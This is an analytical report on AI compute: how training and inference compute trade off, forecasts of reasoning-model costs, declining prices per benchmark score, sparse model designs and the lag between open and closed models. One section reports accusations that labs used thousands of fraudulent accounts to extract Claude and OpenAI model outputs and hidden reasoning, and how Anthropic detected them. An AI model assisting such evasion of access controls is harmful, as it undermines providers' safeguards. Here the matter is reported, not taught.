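$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e}$$

With $p$ and $e$ both at 0.01, only about half of the accepted answers are right, and more attempts don't improve that share. On a harder problem, with $p = 0.001$, the share drops to 9%. Software that checks formal proofs accepts almost no false ones, so a lab can usefully generate huge numbers of attempts at a proof, but no comparably reliable checker exists for essays or business plans.

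### How much training can inference replace?

Before reasoning models existed, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how far a lab can reduce one kind of compute by using more of the other. The table shows both changes in orders of magnitude, so a 3 means a factor of 1,000.

| Technique | Studied on | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | language models | 1.2 | 0.7 |
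| Pruning | image models | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search | the board game Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Many attempts, expensive check | programming | 1 | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, cheap check | programming and mathematics | 3 | 6 |

Overtraining and pruning make each answer cheaper at the price of more training. In pruning, the lab trains a model, removes the least important parameters and trains the rest again. If each round removes 20%, the second round of training costs 0.8 times as much as the first, the third 0.64 times, and so on. After about ten rounds, a tenth of the parameters remain, and training has cost

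$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots \approx \frac{1 - 0.1}{0.2} = 4.5$$

times as much as for the original model. Inference then costs about a tenth as much. The largest image models in the data kept their performance at about this exchange rate, but smaller ones tolerated less pruning.

In the Hex experiment, Villalobos and Atkinson varied the size of the agents and the number of positions each agent searched before a move. Among weak players, 1.6 orders of magnitude more search replaced one order of magnitude of training compute, while among strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude more search replaced 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute. The tradeoff ended at perfect play because scaling the model alone wasn't enough to reach it.

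The most striking rate is for making many attempts when each takes little compute to check. A lab could train with a thousandth of the compute if it used a million times as much inference. For a popular product, this would rarely save compute overall. Microsoft AI's model from the first section took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to pre-train, and a short direct answer takes $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. If each answer took a million times as much, the extra inference would cancel the training saving after about 180,000 answers. The method makes more sense for a few valuable problems, such as unproved theorems. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen this rate only in programming and formal mathematics. For most language tasks, they expected a tenfold saving in training to require 10 to 100 times as much inference.

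They had no figure for chain of thought. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's models and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, this was about nine times GPT-4o's training compute.

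Epoch AI made the same comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its central estimate was that the improvement was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute, with a range of 1 to 100. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each would be equivalent to roughly a threefold increase. Longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens. Matching half an order of magnitude of training compute therefore took at least one order of magnitude more inference compute, a worse rate than for most of the older techniques. The comparison rests on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training.

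A newer comparison comes from Ruiloba Portilla, who worked on it as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team. He looked at how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 111,300 tokens, and a group trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his own numbers give

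$$\log_{10}\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300} \approx \log_{10} 14.4 \approx 1.16$$

The exchange is even better if we count compute instead of tokens. A model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters, so each token takes less compute. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as under the Chinchilla rule, the smaller models use only about 4.5 times as much inference compute as the larger ones, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. This correction is rough because labs don't follow the rule closely. Each group's score is also an average over the best ten models, which may differ in age and training method as well as compute.

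Ruiloba Portilla also tested two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger model had about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference therefore seems a poor substitute for training on hard tasks, where a lab would want it most. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, although on several tests that number has grown over time.

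### The cheapest division between training and inference

From such exchange rates, Epoch AI derives a rule for dividing compute. Let $T$ be the compute for training a model and $I$ the total inference compute over its lifetime. Suppose that $b$ orders of magnitude of training replace $a$ orders of magnitude of inference. Then the lab can move compute from one to the other without changing performance, and its total for a move of size $t$ is

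$$S(t) = 10^{-bt}\,T + 10^{at}\,I$$

If the original plan is already the cheapest, a small move in either direction can't lower the total. The derivative at $t = 0$ must therefore be zero:

$$\ln(10)\,(aI - bT) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad aI = bT \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, a lab that uses ten times as much training compute needs only a tenth as much inference compute for the same performance, and it should divide its compute equally between the two. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each, which would keep performance the same and reduce its total from 101 units to 20.

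With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, about three times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten. The best share for training is then $1/1.5$, or two-thirds, so a lab with 300 units of compute should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. Training 12% more would save 21% of inference but raise the total to about 304, as would a shift of the same size toward inference.

Even different exchange rates between training and inference compute lead to similar splits between the two. For the techniques in the table, the best share for training ranges from 37% with overtraining to 67% with many attempts that are easy to check. Training would take 90% only if one order of magnitude of training compute replaced nine orders of magnitude of inference compute.

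The rule's weak point is that the lab has to know total use in advance. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the lab plans to use 100 units of compute each on training and inference, but customers use the model ten times as much as expected. Inference then takes 1,000 units, for a total of 1,100. A lab that had foreseen the demand would have used about 3.2 times as much compute on training, which would have cut the compute per answer by the same factor, for a total of about 630. The rule also leaves out any extra use that cheaper answers might attract, and it stops working when the lab can no longer trade one kind of compute for the other.

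Epoch AI compared the rule with OpenAI's inference use, which was about 36 trillion tokens a year by Altman's figure. If OpenAI also trained one model of the same size each year on 10 trillion tokens, using three times as much compute per token, training would take about 45% of the total, which is close to half. But this calculation leaves out experiments. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about four times the high estimate for training GPT-4.5, so the training share could be much higher if experiments count as training.

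Total spending doesn't show how a lab divides its compute between training and inference either. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with almost any split.

### Ord's argument that progress will lean on inference

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, over a hundredfold range of compute. Accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% as inference compute increases, but only from about 33% to 66% as RL training compute increases.

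Ord describes the RL line as half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much compute. The exact multiple depends on the shape of the curve. It is about 4,300 (3.6 orders of magnitude) if accuracy rises in a straight line, and about 11,000 (4.0 orders) if accuracy follows an S-curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

By the same reasoning, using ten times as much RL compute improves scores about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord finds this pattern in two later comparisons. OpenAI's o3, which had about ten times the RL compute of o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it used for GPT-5, so the second comparison doesn't test the rule.

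As long as RL is a small part of the budget, scaling it up is cheaper than lengthening every answer. Suppose a lab has spent $100 million on pre-training and $1 million on RL, and spends $100 million a year on inference. Multiplying RL by ten costs $9 million once, while getting the same gain by tripling the length of every answer costs an extra $200 million a year. The next tenfold increase in RL costs $90 million, which is still cheaper. The one after that costs $900 million, so longer answers are then cheaper unless the model is used for more than four and a half years.

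The effects of RL and longer answers are also hard to separate, because much of what RL does is teach a model to use more tokens. In one comparison of Claude models, Ord found that RL improved scores somewhat at a fixed length, but most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. He sees longer answers as giving the model more time rather than making it more intelligent. He concludes that most future gains from this approach will require labs to keep multiplying the number of tokens. Users would then pay for the extra tokens every time they ask a hard question.

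Ord revised part of this forecast within weeks. On 20 October 2025, he expected one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended. The November version allows for "another jump or two". Testing the forecast would require knowing how large a jump has to be and what counts as cheap.

In a separate essay, Ord applies the same concern to a finding by the research group METR that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks. He writes that over seven years, the number of parameters in models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Without efficiency gains, the compute per task would have grown 400 million-fold. Efficiency improved greatly, but Ord thinks the cost of the best performance may still have risen exponentially.

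### Epoch AI's reply

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that RL works largely by making longer answers useful, but doubted both the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that high inference costs will persist.

The figure comes from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers. Ord's November version partly addresses this by including a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, and the range is indeed about a hundredfold. The absolute amounts are still missing, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what else changed as compute increased.

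RL methods have probably also improved since o1. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a widely used method that compares attempts within a group. If OpenAI had doubled the slope of its RL chart, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about a hundredfold, the same as for inference. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the gain may not carry over to a frontier lab. But labs had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, so some easy efficiency gains probably remained.

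Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, because smaller models catch up with larger ones (partly through distillation), chips and inference software improve, and developers train models to reason more concisely. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At the slower rate, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000.

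Epoch AI gives the example of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million, or 8.6 times fewer. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. That is equivalent to a 5.2-fold fall per year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

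Epoch AI also cautions that models may have a minimum size below which they can't do complex work, and that distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI's reply is most relevant to customers who are satisfied with existing abilities. Customers who always want the best model may keep paying high prices, because they switch to a new, expensive model before the old one gets cheap.

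### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both sides. It combines archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and generated more tokens.

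Part of the fall in prices came from competition and better chips. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They found that about a threefold annual improvement remained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimate for GPQA Diamond as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

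Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores rose when the cost of running the benchmark was held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast under this restriction, as expected if Ord is right that much of the progress comes from spending more per answer. Fixing the cost made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL improved models on mathematics and software without making each answer more expensive. If so, RL helped more in those fields than Ord's argument implies.

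*The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, gives a later and even higher estimate of the fall in cost. It tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of about 13 a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, answering a GPQA Diamond question at the same level of accuracy cost about $0.30 with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

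The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that prices drop 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. The early fall is faster possibly because the leading lab can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of that fall is lost profit, and the lab's own compute cost per answer falls more slowly than the price. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that this leaves labs little time to profit from a lead.

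Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Using 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores, he estimates that the price of a token for models of equal ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Companies hardly changed the prices of existing models. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they surpassed.

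| Source | What it measures | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a given benchmark score, best-value models | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, without competition and hardware | about 3 times cheaper |
| Epoch AI (Emberson and Roodman) | cost of a given benchmark score, cheapest model | 13 times cheaper |
| Zhu | posted price per token at equal ability, whole market | 1.7 times cheaper |
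| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running frontier models on benchmarks | 3 to 18 times more expensive |

These results differ partly because Zhu averages over the whole market, while Epoch AI assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest suitable model. Zhu's main index also measures the price per token but not how many tokens a task takes. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token roughly tripled while the total cost fell, so an index of token prices would not have shown the saving.

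Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task. He couldn't establish from his data whether it had risen or fallen, and he withdrew an earlier result in which he claimed to have done so. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest. His failure to find a decline is therefore not evidence against Epoch AI's estimate.

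His monthly figures are stronger evidence against the idea that prices keep falling steadily. The index fell in 2025, with half of the drop in February and September, and did not fall between January and July 2026. A seven-month pause is too short to show that the trend has ended. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within a six-week period in 2026.

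### How widely labs use it

Labs now routinely let users choose how much compute a model uses to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three levels of reasoning effort, and Anthropic let developers set a token budget for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking. In Zhu's data, which run to August 2026, a model with several effort settings has the same price per token at every setting, so higher effort costs more only because the model generates more tokens.

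Some labs also use inference compute to run work in parallel. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 alongside Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version in which several agents work on the same problem at once. Google's Deep Think mode explores several ideas in parallel. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can direct sub-agents that each handle part of a task.

There is less evidence about how much people use these features. In August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, Altman said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free ChatGPT users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI had just begun to choose automatically between quick answers and reasoning, so part of the increase reflects the company's decision and not a change in what users asked for.

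Chips are also becoming better suited to inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which FLOP counts leave out. These figures describe capacity, so they don't show how much inference labs used for longer answers.

Adoption of inference scaling is *confirmed*, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all released products that use it. Villalobos and Atkinson forecast in 2023 that widely used models would stay near the low end of inference compute, with stronger and more expensive versions reserved for internal use or a few customers. That forecast is *undecided* because labs have moved in both directions. They overtrain small models, which makes each token cheaper, but also have those models write long chains of thought.

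### What would settle the dispute

A good test would track the best score models can reach at a fixed cost per task. If that score stalled while the best score at any cost kept rising, Ord's explanation would look right. If both rose at about the same rate, labs would be improving their models without relying on more expensive answers, as Epoch AI expects. Results on GPQA Diamond favour Ord, while those on AIME and SWE-bench Verified favour Epoch AI, but all of them stop in November 2025.

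Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has run a similar test on long tasks. It limited models' costs to a set fraction of what a human would cost, from a quarter down to a 32nd, and estimated the longest task they could complete at least half the time. Even under strict limits, that length doubled in about three months. This is good evidence that the most capable systems aren't becoming too expensive to use. But the limit doubles when a task takes a human twice as long, so the cost per task could still rise as Ord expects.

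Benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of RL from those of longer answers. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024, against 14 for the best models overall, but that difference combines both effects. To separate them, a lab would have to publish a 2026 model's scores at several levels of RL compute and several answer lengths. Ord's estimate would still hold despite the improvements in method if ten times as much RL were worth only three times as many tokens, but it would be out of date if ten times as much RL were worth ten times as many.

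Epoch AI's claim that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time is *confirmed* for benchmark scores and for customers who switch to the cheapest model. The rate of 5 to 10 times a year is *undecided*, because estimates differ widely and benchmarks may overstate the ability of cheap models. Ord's forecast that progress will depend mainly on longer answers is also *undecided*. By late 2025, frontier models had become much more expensive to run, but the forecast concerns what happens after RL has caught up with pre-training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't said whether they have reached that point.

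## Sparse models and distillation at labs with less compute

Reducing the compute needed to train and run models matters most to labs that have few chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. Such a lab can design models that need less compute per token, or it can learn from models that a lab with more compute has already trained.

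Sparse models and distillation close the gap between labs only if they help the lab with less compute more than the lab with more. If Anthropic adopts the same efficient design as a lab with a tenth of its compute, it keeps its tenfold compute advantage.

### Routing tokens to experts

When a token reaches an expert layer in a mixture of experts (MoE), the model represents it as a vector $h$. The router gives each expert $i$ a score $s_i$ for that vector and keeps only the set $S$ of experts with the highest scores. Those experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

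$$y = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}\,E_i(h)$$

If four experts score 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 for a token and the router keeps the top two, those two get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the model does not run the other two.

In Microsoft AI's model, 3.5% of the parameters (35 billion of 1 trillion) are active for each token. This is more than the 1.6% of experts that the router picks, because every token also passes through parts of the model that have no experts.

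*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's version, which also has shared experts that process every token. In the first few layers, a fixed formula, rather than a learned router, assigns experts according to which token it is. DeepSeek also has to balance the load across experts. If the router sent most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding them would fall behind while the rest sat idle.

A sparse model still needs a lot of chips because all its experts have to stay in memory. Even at 4 bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, which alone would fill the memory of ten H100 chips. A company can spread the cost of those chips over many users, but someone running the model at home can't.

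The table gives the developers' own figures for some of the leading open-weight models.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Total parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 22 billion | 235 billion | 9.4% |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 355 billion | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 37 billion | 685 billion | 5.4% |
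| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | 675 billion | 6.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | December 2025 | 15 billion | 309 billion | 4.9% |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 744 billion | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 284 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 3.1% |

All six developers use the sparse design. Laplace's rule would give a probability of $7/8 \approx 0.88$ that a seventh does too, but the six decisions weren't independent, because these labs read each other's papers. The remaining dense models are mainly smaller ones, such as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

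Less is known about closed models. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture of experts, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also use this design, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the design of its current flagship. Near-universal adoption is therefore *confirmed* for large open-weight models and *undecided* for closed ones. Because Google also uses mixture of experts, the design can't explain how labs with less compute keep up.

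### Attending to fewer tokens

MoE does little to reduce the compute needed for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Ordinary attention compares each token with all of them, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Attention therefore takes a lot of compute in long chains of thought and agent tasks.

DeepSeek's engineers added a cheap first pass to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. A small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token $s$ for its relevance to the current token $t$:

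$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\right)$$

Here $k_s$ is a short vector computed from the earlier token, the $q_{t,j}$ are several short vectors computed from the current one, and the $w_{t,j}$ are weights. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Full attention then runs only on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1/64 of the tokens at the end of a 131,072-token text. The indexer still scores every earlier token for each new one, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, but it uses few vectors and low-precision arithmetic.

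DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model. It first froze everything else and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the model's full attention. Then it trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. By the $6ND$ rule, this took about $2.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 6% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3. The company reports large savings on long texts and no substantial loss in benchmark scores. The new model scored four points higher than its predecessor on one independent test of long documents.

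DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the text before searching it. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's two alternating kinds of attention layer. One merges every 4 tokens into a single entry and selects the most relevant entries, much as V3.2 did with tokens. The other merges every 128 tokens, which reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries, few enough to attend to all of them. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

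DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per token and 10% of its memory for storing earlier tokens, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of the compute and 7% of the memory. However, V4-Pro is less accurate at finding information in texts that long. On a test of finding the right item among eight similar ones, its score stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but drops to 0.59 at a million.

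DeepSeek has since reduced the compute needed to read a prompt. In the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most prompt tokens skip most of the computation in the second half of the network. The model uses 8 billion active parameters to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer. It has 552 billion parameters, plus another 196 billion in a component called Engram. This design suits agents, which read far more than they write.

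DeepSeek publishes its methods for sparse models, so richer labs can copy them. The lab with the best model can't copy distillation in the same way, because it has no stronger model to learn from.

### What a student learns from its teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. DeepSeek does this with its own models. It trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and so on, then has a single student write answers and adjusts it to reduce

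$$\sum_y p_S(y)\,\log\frac{p_S(y)}{p_T(y)}$$

at each token, where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token $y$. The sum is zero when the two agree.

Customers of a closed model usually can't see all of its token probabilities, so a lab that wants to learn from a competitor's model has to train on the text it produces instead. The lab can also use the competitor's model to grade its own model's attempts or to write tasks for RL.

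The amount of text can be small. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into several smaller Qwen and Llama models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. One pass over that text with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for R1's own RL training. Epoch AI compares the results for Qwen:

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
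|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Skill at the easier mathematics transfers well even to the smallest model. Skill at science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge, transfers less well. The smallest model's 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse at recalling facts, although human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

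Distillation also doesn't replace RL. A model for long tasks needs practice with its own mistakes, so a lab still has to build environments and pay for the training. A leading lab can limit distillation by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers.

### Accusations and replies

The public accusations began in January 2025, soon after R1's release, when David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* connects that statement with more detailed claims by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early 2026.

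Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detail. The company accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Lab | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the lab was after | Possible tokens |
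|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading for RL, politically safe answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | 130 billion |

MiniMax seems to have depended on Claude much more than DeepSeek did. MiniMax may have collected more than thirty times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1, enough to matter a good deal in post-training. DeepSeek would have collected less than half as much as it used to distil R1, so unless it had other sources, Claude's answers can explain only a small part of its progress. DeepSeek used some of its prompts to have Claude score answers against a rubric, which could have been useful for RL without adding much text.

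A company can detect distillation from the pattern of requests. Anthropic looked for huge numbers of similar prompts about a narrow skill from many accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

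Outsiders can only compare the models' writing. One method groups models by the words and phrases they use unusually often. Based on this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. But models can also pick up similar wording from chatbot text on the web, and a writer at Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give such evidence.

More accusations followed:

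- In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.
- In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest campaign against it so far.
- In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the eight months to August. According to news coverage carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, it accused seven China-based labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.
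- The same month, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall.
- On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with related activity among more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group to Moonshot.

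The accused companies have said little. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, before the 2026 accusations, DeepSeek wrote that some web pages in its pre-training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't included such text on purpose. Alibaba hadn't replied to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to its article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

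Some of the best evidence of distillation comes from the people who do it. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained a Qwen model on them. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. These open admissions concern research papers rather than a lab's released flagship model.

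The claim that leading Chinese labs distil American models for their flagship releases is *undecided* by the standard used for the other forecasts. Anthropic has good evidence of what its customers asked for, but it can't see what they trained on. Microsoft's refusal to distil is equally hard to check from outside.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI considers three ways a lab could offset having a tenth of the richer labs' compute. The first is to invent better methods faster. A shortage of chips encourages labs to use them efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced several widely used techniques. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the richer labs pay junior researchers about twice as much. Neither Google nor OpenAI was short of chips when Google developed the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) and OpenAI developed reasoning models.

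A lab with less compute can also copy the leaders' methods. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a lab that copies has to work out which parts of a method matter and then train a new model, and by then the leader has moved on. Richer labs also pick up ideas from labs with less compute, especially from those that publish their models.

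The third way is distillation, which Epoch AI thinks can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on a narrow test. It tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it.

We can test that conclusion against how far open models actually lag. Suppose training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and better methods are worth another threefold, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. The threefold figure is an assumption. If the poorer labs were no more efficient than the richer ones, a tenfold gap would put them behind by

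$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 15} \approx 0.85 \text{ years,}$$

or about ten months. The measured lag is shorter. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on its Capabilities Index.

Four months is a low estimate of the lag because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. When it required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the best models' rate of about 14 points a year. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, five months earlier.

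Other measures of the lag give a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it from a different index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* project each tested hacking skills.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
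| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek's own results on reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 with Claude models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that could come from outside hosts running the open models badly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent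 tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

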